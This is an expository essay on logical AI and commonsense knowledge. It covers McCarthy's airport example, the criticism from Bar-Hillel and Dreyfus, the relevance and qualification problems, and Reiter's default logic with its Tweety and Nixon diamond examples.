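# Can formal logic represent everyday practical knowledge and conclusions about what ought to be done?

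## What does it mean to represent knowledge in a formal logic?

Logical AI is an approach to artificial intelligence in which people write what a machine should know as sentences in a formal language, and a program deduces from those sentences what the machine should do. John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, proposed it at a symposium in Teddington, England, in 1958. He was most interested in commonsense knowledge, which is what nearly every adult knows about objects, people and actions but seldom states. For example, a parked car is usually still there an hour later, and a person sitting at a desk can get up and walk to the door.

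Critics doubted from the start that logic could express this kind of knowledge, or that a machine could do much with it in that form. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made the best-known case against the project, and logicians developed new logics for exceptions, change and obligations. The dispute now matters more in practice because some researchers want mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe. Such a proof requires a formal statement of what counts as safe and a formal description of the world in which the system acts, so any difficulty in writing these is also a difficulty for the proof.

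### Sentences, interpretations and proofs

A formal logic is a language with exact grammar and meaning, together with rules that determine which sentences follow from which. The standard one is first-order logic, the core of classical logic. Its simplest sentences apply a predicate (a word for a property or a relation) to names. For example, hot(a) means that the thing named a is hot, and in(b, a) means that b is in a. The signs ∧, ∨, ¬ and → stand for "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". General statements use two quantifiers, ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "there is at least one".

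McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, used a small example about sterilizing a container. Lightly adapted, it has four premises:

1. ∀x (∀y (bacterium(y) ∧ in(y, x) → dead(y)) → sterile(x)). A container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead.
2. ∀x ∀y (hot(x) ∧ in(y, x) → hot(y)). Whatever is in a hot container is hot.
3. ∀y (bacterium(y) ∧ hot(y) → dead(y)). A hot bacterium is a dead one.
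4. hot(a). Container a is hot.

Any bacterium in a is hot by premises 2 and 4, so it is dead by premise 3. All the bacteria in a are therefore dead, and sterile(a) follows by premise 1. This proof doesn't require counting or naming the bacteria. McCarthy contrasted it with a program that did the same task by going through the known bacteria one by one. The program was written in Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted form of logic.

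Logicians define "follows" in two ways. On the first definition, a conclusion follows from premises if it has a proof, which is a finite series of steps that the rules allow because of their form alone. The second definition is based on meaning and uses interpretations. An interpretation fixes which things exist, what each name refers to and which things each predicate is true of. In Graham Priest's textbook *An Introduction to Non-Classical Logic*, premises entail a conclusion if every interpretation that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Without premise 3, for instance, the entailment fails, because if a single heat-resistant bacterium survives in the hot container, the remaining premises are all true and sterile(a) is false.

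For first-order logic, the two definitions agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* divides this result into soundness (no proof leads from true premises to a false conclusion) and completeness (every entailed conclusion has a proof). Neither property guarantees that the premises are true. Premise 3 is false in real kitchens because some bacteria survive boiling, but checking the proof would not reveal this.

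Entailment of this kind is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy explained why under both definitions. A proof is still a proof when premises are added, and every interpretation that makes the larger set of premises true also makes the smaller set true. Monotonicity suits mathematics, but everyday conclusions can be withdrawn when new information arrives. Someone who agrees to build a bird cage will plan to put a top on it, and will drop that plan on learning that the bird is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) attributes the difference to risk. A mathematical proof has to cover every contingency, whereas a sensible traveler ignores the chance of an earthquake on the way to the airport and accepts that the plan may fail.

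Classical logic is also unforgiving about conflict. A set of sentences is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Suppose an inspector finds live bacteria in container a and adds ¬sterile(a) to the four premises. Both sterile(a) and ¬sterile(a) now follow, and so does everything else:

1. sterile(a).
2. Therefore sterile(a) ∨ Q, where Q is any sentence at all, since an "or" sentence is true when one of its sides is.
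3. But ¬sterile(a).
4. Therefore Q.

Q can be any sentence, such as "there are trees on the moon". William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris, seems to have been the first to prove this, and logicians now call it the principle of explosion. The definition by meaning leads to the same result, because no interpretation makes both halves of a contradiction true, so none can be a counterexample. This is a serious problem for a large store of everyday facts from many contributors, since a single contradiction about one container would entail every sentence in the language, including every instruction to act. Paraconsistent logics prevent this by giving up one of the steps above.

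### The airport problem

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which nobody had yet written. People would improve its behavior just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy preferred statements to step-by-step commands because their meaning depends less on their order and because they have logical consequences that the speaker need not spell out. He proposed that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

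His illustration was a trip. McCarthy is sitting at his desk at home, his car is at home too, and he wants to go to the airport. The solution is to walk to the car and drive. He wrote out seventeen premises from which the program was to find this, beginning with where things are:

- at(I, desk) and at(desk, home) for the traveler and his desk, at(car, home) for the car, at(home, county) and at(airport, county) for the two ends of the trip
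- at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z)

The second line makes "at" transitive, so that the desk, being at home, is also in the county. (In this formula and the ones below, single small letters stand for anything whatever, as if a ∀ stood in front. In the rules for walking and driving, r is a region, and p and q are places in it.) Then come the rules for walking and driving, two facts about distances, and the effect of going somewhere:

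- walkable(r) ∧ at(p, r) ∧ at(q, r) ∧ at(I, p) → can(go(p, q, walking))
- drivable(r) ∧ at(p, r) ∧ at(q, r) ∧ at(car, p) ∧ at(I, car) → can(go(p, q, driving))
- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)

In words, a person can walk from one place to another if both lie in a region small enough for walking and the person is at the starting point. A person can drive between two places in a larger region if the car is at the starting point and the person is at the car.

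The fourteenth premise is want(at(I, airport)). The last three hold for problems of this sort in general. One introduces a predicate with the odd name canachult: canachult(x, y, z) means that where x holds, action y is possible and ultimately brings about z. Another chains two such actions into a small program, prog(y, z), "first y, then z". The last reads:

- x ∧ canachult(x, prog(y, z), w) ∧ want(w) → do(y)

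If x holds, if doing y and then z leads from x to w, and if I want w, then do y.

The program first deduces that McCarthy can walk from his desk to his car, because both are at home and home is walkable. It then deduces that, once at the car, he can drive from home to the airport, because both are in the county and the county is drivable. The chaining premise joins these two steps, and the final premise yields do(go(desk, car, walking)). When the program deduces an imperative sentence like this, it carries it out.

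Fifteen of the seventeen premises concern places, movement and the effects of actions. On their own, they entail that McCarthy could reach the airport, but nothing about whether to set off. The instruction depends on the other two premises: the wish, which somebody has to supply, and the rule that turns a wish and a plan into a command. The example therefore uses a wish to get from practical knowledge to a conclusion about what to do. Whether logic can also derive what somebody ought to do is a separate question.

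The final rule is cruder than it looks. If the program's premises also include a two-step plan that begins with calling a taxi, the commands to call a taxi and to walk to the car both follow. If we then add the premise that the airline has cancelled the flight, the command to walk to the car still follows, because the logic is monotonic.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, thought McCarthy's paper fit for a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He raised four technical complaints in *Discussion of the Paper*, which the proceedings printed after McCarthy's text. About forty years later, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues revisited each complaint in *Getting to the Airport*, with much better tools.

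Bar-Hillel first objected that "at", if it means "in the immediate neighborhood of", is not transitive, or else everything would be next to everything. McCarthy answered that he had not been formalizing the English word and had used "at" only as a convenient label for the relation of a sub-place to a place. Lifschitz and colleagues agree with Bar-Hillel on this point, since someone who sits at a desk does not occupy a part of it. They fix the problem by stipulating that "desk" names the desk's immediate surroundings, which they admit is ad hoc.

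He also found it incredible that "walk to your car" could follow from the premises by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or one could cancel the flight. Lifschitz and colleagues grant this too. In their account, a plan solves a planning problem the way the number 5 might solve an equation. Other plans may solve the problem equally well, so nobody should expect any one of them to follow logically from the problem's statement.

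Bar-Hillel also complained that McCarthy's notation left out time, such as when the traveler is at his desk, when he must be at the airport, and how fast the car goes. This was not entirely fair, because the predicate "did" separates an action from its result. But the notation could not describe several actions carried out in a row, so it could not represent whether the car is still at home when its owner gets to it.

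Bar-Hillel said his major point was that a machine given countless millions of facts must still pick out the few that are relevant as premises. He did not believe that any program could separate the facts that matter for a given problem from all the others in the universe.

McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee its premises, and that he had offered his example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning and did not claim to solve a practical problem. He said the two men disagreed about where the difficulty lay. He expected the conceptual problems to show up even in small examples, and solving them there to make larger ones easy. His reply on relevance did not address the objection. He took the complaint to be about his assumption that the premises would be in the machine's memory, and explained that he had left out sentences such as "it is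 possible to drive from my home to the airport" because n places in the county would require n(n − 1) of them, and nobody remembers them all.

### Three claims in one word

Saying that logic can represent a piece of knowledge may mean that someone can write each fact as a sentence with the intended meaning. It may instead mean that the right conclusions follow from the sentences and the wrong ones do not, or that a reasoner who has the sentences can find the relevant ones among everything else it knows and finish in time. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, and most of what researchers have learned since 1958 bears more on some of these claims than on others. For example, a database of a million everyday facts would show that people can write such facts down, but not whether any program can find the few that are relevant to a particular task.

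The airport problem gives some reason to think that everyday facts can be written in formal logic, since a single convention fixed the trouble with "at". McCarthy later wrote that a language must be able to express the information people actually have, which is usually partial. For example, a three-year-old knows that a store clerk takes money and hands over goods, but not what an employee is, and a usable language must be able to record just that much. McCarthy thought the airport premises covered only a small part of the subject. In a working note, *The travel problem in FOL and Prolog* (1983), he wrote that a fuller treatment of a trip would have to include facts that change, obstacles, and the gathering of information along the way.

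Getting the right conclusions took longer. Lifschitz and colleagues needed a nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion, to express the assumption that things stay where they are unless something moves them. They also had to supply facts that no human traveler would think to mention, such as that the car does not fit into the space around the desk. Without that fact, the program could have planned for the traveler to drive from the airport directly to his desk at home. With these additions, software called the Causal Calculator found McCarthy's two-step plan in a reported 0.08 seconds.

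That figure is for a world with six named things (the traveler, the desk, the car, the home, the airport and the county), and people had selected every premise. Finding the relevant premises and finishing in time are separate problems. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is provable. A program can search for a proof, but if none exists, the search may never end. Even when the wanted conclusion could be reached, McCarthy reported in 1990, general theorem provers commonly produced many useless conclusions first, so programmers used narrower languages that were easier to control.

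McCarthy anticipated this problem. In the 1959 paper, he placed the advice taker's intelligence, "if any", in the procedures that choose the premises, and warned that the program should never run its deduction routine on everything it knows, because that would take too long. He sketched a filing system as a remedy. The program would look up what it had stored under the wish to be at the airport, then under the wish to be anywhere, then under wishes in general. It would also search outward from the desk and the airport until it found the driving rule, which would lead it to the walking rule. The search succeeds because McCarthy filed each rule where the program would look, and he left the general method for another paper. Lifschitz and colleagues, who consider every other difficulty in the example solved, wrote that AI researchers had "about as little to say" on this one as in 1959.

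## Why did Dreyfus say that everyday understanding cannot be formalized?

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, and students from its AI laboratory came to his course on Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher who wrote about everyday activity. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls them telling him that philosophers had spent two thousand years failing to understand intelligence and that the laboratory was now succeeding. He concluded that the laboratory had inherited a theory from Descartes, Leibniz and Kant, who treated understanding as combining symbols by rules, and that AI researchers were trying to make this theory work on a computer without knowing where it came from.

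Dreyfus published his case in 1972 as *What Computers Can't Do* and revised it in 1979 and 1992. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few that matter, and Dreyfus made that question central. He argued that people don't normally do this by reasoning from facts, so more facts and better rules would not enable a machine to do it.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, gives the argument in pieces across the book. Put in order, the steps are these:

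1. Logical AI rests on two assumptions. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can describe intelligent behavior, whether or not people have those rules in their heads. The ontological assumption is that the facts people think with come in separate, definite pieces, which mean the same in every situation.
2. Facts do not come like that. What a thing is, and whether it matters, depends on a background of shared practices, purposes and bodily abilities.
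3. This background is mostly know-how. People are able to do certain things, and they do not hold the ability as a set of beliefs.
4. Every rule about everyday life applies only "everything else being equal", so anyone who uses it must judge that the present case is a normal one.
5. If a second rule makes that judgment, it too applies only when everything else is equal, and a third rule has to judge that, and so on without end.
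6. People do manage to act, so something other than a rule must end the regress. The background in step 3 ends it.
7. Nobody can therefore state the background completely as facts and rules, and a program that has only facts and rules will lack common sense.

Dreyfus wavered about how strong step 7 is. In the 1992 introduction he wrote that no one had proved this kind of AI impossible, and that making the background explicit merely seemed hopeless to him. Elsewhere in the same book he wrote that our sense of what we are is "necessarily, on pain of regress, something we can never explicitly know". He also saw that a proof would be awkward to give, since anyone who cites a fact to show that the background can't be represented has represented that fact. The argument is most defensible as a reasoned prediction.

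### Facts and their background

The epistemological assumption is about what a theory of intelligent behavior can look like, not about how people think. *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* distinguishes it from the psychological assumption, which Dreyfus also attacked, that the mind itself works like a digital computer. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed the first edition for The New York Review of Books in November 1973, explained the difference by pointing out that differential equations describe how planets move, although no planet solves an equation. Much of what Dreyfus says about human experience is therefore evidence against the psychological assumption but does not refute the epistemological one.

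Step 1 also overstates what logical AI needs. In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) pointed out that his 1958 proposal kept pictures in whatever data structure was convenient and allowed computations other than deduction. The proposal required logical sentences only for the machine's general reasoning.

For step 2, Dreyfus's main example is a chair. Describing a chair as a collection of wooden parts won't help anyone pick out chairs, because they come in countless shapes. A chair is something to sit on, and it has that function because of how human knees bend, because people get tired, and because there are tables and desks to sit at. Knowing about chairs also includes knowing how to sit in one differently at an interview than in a bar. A logician will answer that these are just more facts, and that Dreyfus has already stated several of them. Dreyfus replies that each fact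 needs others before it makes sense, and that nobody has a reason to expect the list to end.

Dreyfus had earlier described the same problem as a circle, in which the meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the context and the context depends on the meanings of the words. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked in the MIT laboratory, replied to Dreyfus's papers of 1965 and 1967 in a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He answered the circle with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone determines x or y, and each unknown depends on the other, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Papert charged Dreyfus with the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out.

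Papert was right that mutual dependence is no obstacle in itself. But both unknowns in his equations are identified in advance, while a story doesn't come with a list of the facts that bear on it. In a June 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus gave the example "The book is in the pen." A reader who knows the usual sizes of books and pens will take the pen to be a playpen, but in a James Bond film it might be a fountain pen. Dreyfus thought that anything people know could matter for understanding some sentence. Papert conceded a small version of this difficulty when he wrote that almost nothing was known about how fast a computer could find the items in a large store that most resemble a given one.

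### The second kite

Dreyfus worked out steps 4 and 5 using a children's story. Around 1972 Eugene Charniak, a student of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at MIT, was trying to write a program that could understand such stories. In this one, it is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet have gone to buy presents. Janet decides on a kite. Penny objects that Jack already has a kite, and adds, "He will make you take it back." A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, but a program that relies on grammar alone will conclude that Jack wants his old kite returned to the store, because that is the last kite mentioned.

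Minsky proposed handling such cases with frames. A frame is a stored description of a typical situation, with slots to fill in and a default value for each slot. A birthday-party frame can specify that guests bring presents and usually buy them in stores. The program also needs the information that people who have one of something don't want another. In the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) asked which frame this information belongs in, since it isn't specifically about birthdays, gifts or household objects.

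It also isn't true. In the notation of the airport example, a first attempt would be:

- has(x, y) ∧ samekind(y, z) → ¬wants(x, z)

If x has y, and z is the same kind of thing, x does not want z. This works for Jack's kites and fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. We could exempt cookies, but a child who already has a cookie three feet across has enough. A cookie monster would still want more. With only these corrections, the rule becomes:

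- has(x, y) ∧ samekind(y, z) ∧ ¬(cookie(z) ∧ (¬giant(y) ∨ monster(x))) → ¬wants(x, z)

Marbles and dollar bills would each need their own conditions. Papert and his colleague Ira Goldstein had suggested that anything unusual in a story will be stated, but Dreyfus replied that it often isn't. If the present were a bag of cookies, for example, the story would not include an explanation that cookies are an exception.

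McCarthy had an answer to this part of the argument. He imagined an engineer who enters a law against bribing public officials into a database for prosecutors. Twenty years later, a man offers $5,000 to someone he believes is the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles, but the governor never signed the commission, so the recipient was not an official. This raises the question of whether the man attempted to bribe a public official. McCarthy thought the engineer need not foresee that question, because the database can treat the law as unambiguous in the case at hand by default, unless someone shows that it is ambiguous.

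This weakens step 5. If a reasoner is allowed to apply a rule until an exception turns up, it can use a rule with an unlimited number of possible exceptions without first consulting another rule that certifies the case as normal. In court, though, a defense lawyer has every reason to point out the missing signature, whereas nobody points out the size of the cookie to the program. The program needs knowledge of appetites and cookie sizes, and it has to apply that knowledge at the right moment.

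That leads to a second regress, in choosing among stored situations. Suppose a program reads about well-dressed babies and new toys. It must decide whether to apply the frame for a birthday party or the one for a beauty contest. If it uses another frame to make that decision, it needs a way to choose that frame too. Dreyfus concluded that frames would lead to "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". The psychologist and AI researcher Roger Schank used similar structures, called scripts. In his restaurant script, the customer enters, orders, eats and pays. But people also go into restaurants to make a phone call, look for a lost umbrella, ask for a job or inspect the kitchen, and readers of a story usually see at once that such a visitor isn't there for a meal.

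This is the relevance problem: finding, among everything known, what matters in the present situation. Dreyfus regarded the frame problem, the technical question of how to state what an action leaves unchanged, as one version of it. (Minsky's frames have no special connection with that problem.)

### What the regress proves

Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z plainly follows, but he refuses to accept Z until Achilles writes down another premise, C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". When Achilles does, the Tortoise asks for a premise D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and so on. The usual moral is that a rule of inference can't just be another premise, and that at some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion.

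The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument about action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently required first considering another rule, nobody could ever begin.

Computers easily avoid the Tortoise's regress. A theorem prover that has A, B and "if A and B, then Z" writes down Z because its code makes it do so, without looking for a sentence that permits the step. A program can avoid a regress about relevance in the same way. McCarthy's advice taker was to find its premises through its filing system, without deducing where to look, though such a procedure may fetch the wrong facts.

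The regress shows that a reasoner can't always choose its rules by consulting further rules, but not that there are no rules or that no formal description fits how people choose. Williams made this objection in his review. Dreyfus, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, had said that justifications end in facts of human life, in what we simply do. Williams agreed that such facts exist but saw no reason to think them inexplicable. He argued that until someone explained why they must remain inexplicable, it would be unclear why a machine could not have knowledge of them, or "some weak but adequate version" of it.

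The comparison with Carroll is limited, because the step the Tortoise refuses to take fits on one line and is the same for every subject, whereas seeing that Janet's kite is the one to be returned seems to draw on a great deal of the reader's knowledge. The regress shows that people must have some mechanism for doing this, but not how complicated it is or whether anyone could write it as a program.

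In his 1974 letter, Dreyfus said that he had never offered a proof of impossibility. He relied on the record of existing programs, which succeeded when only a few clearly specified things could matter and failed when anything might. In checkers, for example, the color and position of a piece matter, but its temperature never does. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss colored blocks on a screen because nothing outside the blocks was relevant, whereas Charniak's stories involved owning, giving and wanting. In his reply, Williams apologized for overlooking Dreyfus's denial that he had a proof, but doubted that Dreyfus had kept to it consistently. Williams still thought Dreyfus had given no convincing reason why a machine could not have a fragment of human intelligence, or the intelligence of a simpler animal.

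### Know-how and knowledge-that

Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, gave the fullest defense of step 3 by describing how people acquire a skill. A beginner at driving shifts gear when the speedometer reads 10. With some practice, the driver goes by the sound of the engine, and later judges what matters for a particular purpose, such as the road surface on an exit ramp. A proficient driver senses that the car is going too fast and then works out what to do. An expert just does the right thing. Dreyfus added that a chess grandmaster can play good chess while doing mathematics, so conscious reasoning can't be producing the moves. He compared the beginner's rules to training wheels because he thought experts stop using the rules altogether, rather than following them unconsciously.

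The chess evidence rules out conscious calculation, but players could still be computing unconsciously. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, observed that people have very partial access to their own brain processes, so failing to notice any steps is poor evidence that there are none. In 1979 Dreyfus expected that wherever expertise rests on experience, some experts would continue to outperform the best programs, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, so we learn little from its victory about how grandmasters see a board. The victory does show that a machine can get the result in another way, which supports Williams's 1973 complaint that Dreyfus tended to confuse what solving a problem requires with what it feels like for a person to solve it.

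Philosophers also dispute whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. Ryle thought it was, and step 3 depends on something close to his view. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against it in *Knowing How* (2001). In their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way of riding, she knows that it is a way for her to ride. Part of their case is grammatical, because "knows how to ride" has the same form as "knows where to find a newspaper", which plainly means knowing that one is in a certain place. They also distinguish know-how from ability, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play but no longer can.

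They reply that Ryle's regress never starts, because people can use a piece of knowledge without considering it first. For example, someone who turns a doorknob and pushes is using the knowledge that this opens the door, usually without thinking about it.

This does not show that know-how can be stored in a database. Hannah might watch a cyclist and know that his way of riding is a way for her to ride, without knowing how to ride that way herself. Stanley and Williamson therefore require that she know this under a "practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she grasps the way of riding as something to do. A formal language can name that way of riding and state that it works for Hannah, but storing that sentence doesn't enable a program to ride.

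For many purposes this doesn't matter to a logician. McCarthy's premises include that the traveler can drive from home to the airport, but they leave out how to steer, which is left to whoever carries out the command. This works as long as the skill is needed only after the decision. Dreyfus denied that, because he thought the skill includes the sense of what matters that guides the decision. Stanley and Williamson's account of knowledge doesn't settle that disagreement.

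### The dog that did not bark

In his 1986 replies to Dreyfus, McCarthy accepted that the problem of commonsense knowledge was "unsolved to this day" but said that more was necessary to prove it unsolvable. He also argued that science takes a long time. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and formal nonmonotonic reasoning had arrived only in the late 1970s. This is a fair reply to the claim that the problem is unsolvable, but a weaker reply to a prediction based on a pattern of failures. McCarthy himself granted part of that pattern when he acknowledged that the facts in every AI program of the time were too specialized to put into a general commonsense database unchanged.

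McCarthy also wrote that advocates of logic rely on its usefulness in combining information from different sources. In one Sherlock Holmes story, for example, a racehorse disappears at night. Holmes infers that the horse's trainer took it because the dog did not bark and the trainer was the dog's master. The Dreyfus brothers described each skill as learned separately, through practice. McCarthy objected that their account made no use of the fact that people communicate mainly in declarative sentences.

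This objection is strong because Holmes has never practiced with this dog or this stable, and he learns some of what he needs by being told. Whatever happens in his head must be able to combine facts from different witnesses, as a logic combines premises.

But the same example illustrates the relevance problem. Once somebody has written down that the dog barks at strangers, that it did not bark, and that someone came for the horse, it follows that the visitor was not a stranger. (It does not strictly follow that the visitor was the trainer, since the dog may have known other people.) The hard part was noticing the dog's silence among all the things that did not happen that night.

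### Neurons and sentences

Someone can deny that everyday understanding can be written as sentences and still accept that a computer could have it. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace this view to Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in the 1950s. He thought it was easier to write axioms for a physical system and then find out how it behaves than to write axioms for the behavior and then design a system to fit them.

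Both methods use formal description, but they describe different things. McCarthy's premises are about cars and airports. The equations of a simulated network are about units, the strengths of the connections between them, and how training changes those strengths. None of the equations refers to kites, even if the network can correctly identify which kite goes back to the store. A complete printout of such a network would formally describe something that understands the story, but it would not state what people know about presents. Although the advice taker was meant to be corrected by adding sentences, nobody could correct the network's errors about birthdays by adding a sentence to the printout.

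Dreyfus had allowed that people might one day build an artificial organism, provided that it worked by continuous (analog) processes. Williams answered in 1973 that whoever could build one would understand its structure, and that it was unclear why a digital machine could not then model it. The philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in to support Dreyfus, replied that the brain might not have separable working parts, in which case such a model might be impossible even in principle. By 1992 Dreyfus was welcoming neural networks simulated on ordinary computers, and said that they were not the kind of symbol system he had been attacking. He still objected to the attempt to write down what people know as facts and rules. Present-day language models are also trained networks, so their successes do not straightforwardly refute him.

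### Relevance without stored facts

In 2007 Dreyfus reviewed *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), by the philosopher Michael Wheeler. He quotes Wheeler's statement of the relevance problem, which has two parts. A system in a changing world must take account of whatever matters, changed or unchanged, and ignore the rest. It must also retrieve, and if necessary revise, only the beliefs that are relevant to what it is doing. Wheeler requires that the system do this without magic, so it is not enough to say that people have a sense of relevance.

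Wheeler thought a solution might already be emerging from research on robots and animals that act in close contact with their surroundings. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had built robots that relied on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world, which could go out of date. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to things according to their current role, for example as a block of ice close enough to kick. Wheeler wanted to keep modest representations tied to particular actions.

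Dreyfus agreed with Wheeler that it was time for a positive account, but rejected the one Wheeler gave. Brooks's robots respond to a fixed set of features, and Pengi's programmers decided in advance what could matter, so in Dreyfus's view both systems avoid the relevance problem without solving it. Against Wheeler, he argued that skilled activity involves no representations at all when it is going well. For example, a person leaving a room just goes out, without representing the door as a door.

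He preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded brain activity in alert, moving rabbits. Freeman found that when a rabbit sniffs something, every neuron in its olfactory bulb takes part in the response. In his model, the bulb's activity settles into a pattern that depends on what the smell has meant to the animal before, such as food, and learning a new smell slightly shifts all the other patterns. In a rabbit that works like this, past experience has already shaped the response to a smell, so there is no list of facts to search.

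This is a plausible explanation of how some animals deal with relevance without using sentences, and Dreyfus left open whether a digital computer could model it. But the rabbit's task is easier than Holmes's in one respect, because the rabbit has encountered carrots before and can smell this one, while Holmes has to rely on what other people tell him about a night when he wasn't there.

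## How can a logic cope with exceptions and with change?

McCarthy answered Dreyfus's regress of rules by letting a reasoner apply a rule until an exception turns up. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. From the late 1970s, researchers built logics in which a new premise can remove a conclusion, and they tried them on two problems that come up in any plan of action. The first is that an action can fail for more reasons than anyone can list. The second is that an action leaves nearly everything in the world unchanged, and a logic needs a concise way to express this.

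### The potato in the tail pipe

Suppose we want to write down how to start a car. A first attempt would be:

- turnkey(x) → starts(x)

In words, if someone turns the key in car x, then x starts. This is false of a car with a dead battery or an empty tank. It is also false of a car with a potato in its tail pipe, a standard example that Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, traces to McCarthy. If we keep the rule and then learn about a potato, both starts(x) and ¬starts(x) follow, and a contradiction entails every sentence in the language. So we might add conditions:

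- turnkey(x) ∧ charged(x) ∧ fueled(x) ∧ ¬potato(x) → starts(x)

The contradiction is gone, but the list is still incomplete, and now nobody can conclude that the car will start without first establishing that the tail pipe is clear. Drivers don't check their tail pipes, and Thielscher points out that checking wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because somebody could block the pipe while the driver walks round to the front door.

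The qualification problem is that no one can list all the conditions under which an action succeeds. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy gave the example of a rowboat, which needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and people can always think of another requirement. He also imagined giving someone a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

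This man, whom McCarthy called a dunce, makes no mistake by the standards of classical logic, because the text of the puzzle does not rule out a bridge or entail that the boat floats.

### Default logic

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, added a new kind of rule to first-order logic. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated what we infer by such rules as beliefs that later observations may overturn. (The journal version appeared in 1980.) A default has the form

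- α : β / γ

and means "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, then believe γ". Reiter's names for the parts are the prerequisite (α), the justification (β) and the consequent (γ). The rule that birds fly becomes:

- bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

If our only fact is bird(Tweety), nothing rules out flies(Tweety), so we conclude that Tweety flies. Now suppose we learn two more things:

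- penguin(Tweety)
- penguin(x) → ¬flies(x)

These entail ¬flies(Tweety), so the justification is no longer consistent with what we believe, and the default doesn't apply. We withdraw the conclusion without contradiction, and whoever wrote the rule about birds did not have to think of penguins. Similarly, with the default turnkey(x) : starts(x) / starts(x), we expect the car to start unless something we have learned, such as the potato, entails that it won't.

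The explanation so far is circular, since the defaults that apply depend on what we believe, and what we believe depends on the defaults that apply. Reiter handled this by defining whole sets of beliefs, which he called extensions. The definition, which the University of Groningen's *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* gives in compact form, begins with a guess. Let S be any set of sentences. Let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

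- contains all the facts,
- contains everything that its own members entail, and
- contains γ for every default α : β / γ such that α is in Γ(S) and ¬β is not in S.

S is an extension if Γ(S) = S. We use the guess S only to test whether justifications are consistent, and every belief in Γ(S) must come from the facts and the rules. Suppose someone guesses, for no reason, that Tweety the bird does not fly. That guess blocks the default, so we can derive only that Tweety is a bird and whatever this entails. The result lacks ¬flies(Tweety), so it differs from the guess, and the guess is not an extension. If we required only a smallest set that contains the facts and obeys the defaults, we would accept this groundless belief.

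Some sets of defaults have no extension. One example is a default with no prerequisite, whose justification is that the store is open and whose consequent is that the store is closed. Someone who has not concluded that the store is closed must conclude that it is, but that conclusion removes the justification for drawing it. This can't happen with the rules for birds and cars, because their justification and consequent are the same sentence. Reiter called such defaults normal and developed a complete proof method for them.

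Other sets have several extensions. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

- quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)
- republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

If we apply the Quaker rule to Nixon first, we add pacifist(Nixon) to our beliefs, which blocks the Republican rule. If we apply the Republican rule first, it blocks the Quaker rule. So Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in another. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

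What should we conclude about Nixon? Reiter thought that a reasoner picks one extension and reasons within it until new information forces a change. In credulous reasoning, a sentence passes if it belongs to at least one extension, so "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" both pass. In skeptical reasoning, a sentence has to belong to every extension. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, chose the skeptical test, which leaves us only with "Nixon is a pacifist or he is not". They did not regard this as a fault, because it is hard to imagine what else a logic should allow us to conclude. (Philosophers have since used defaults for moral reasons, which conflict in a similar way.)

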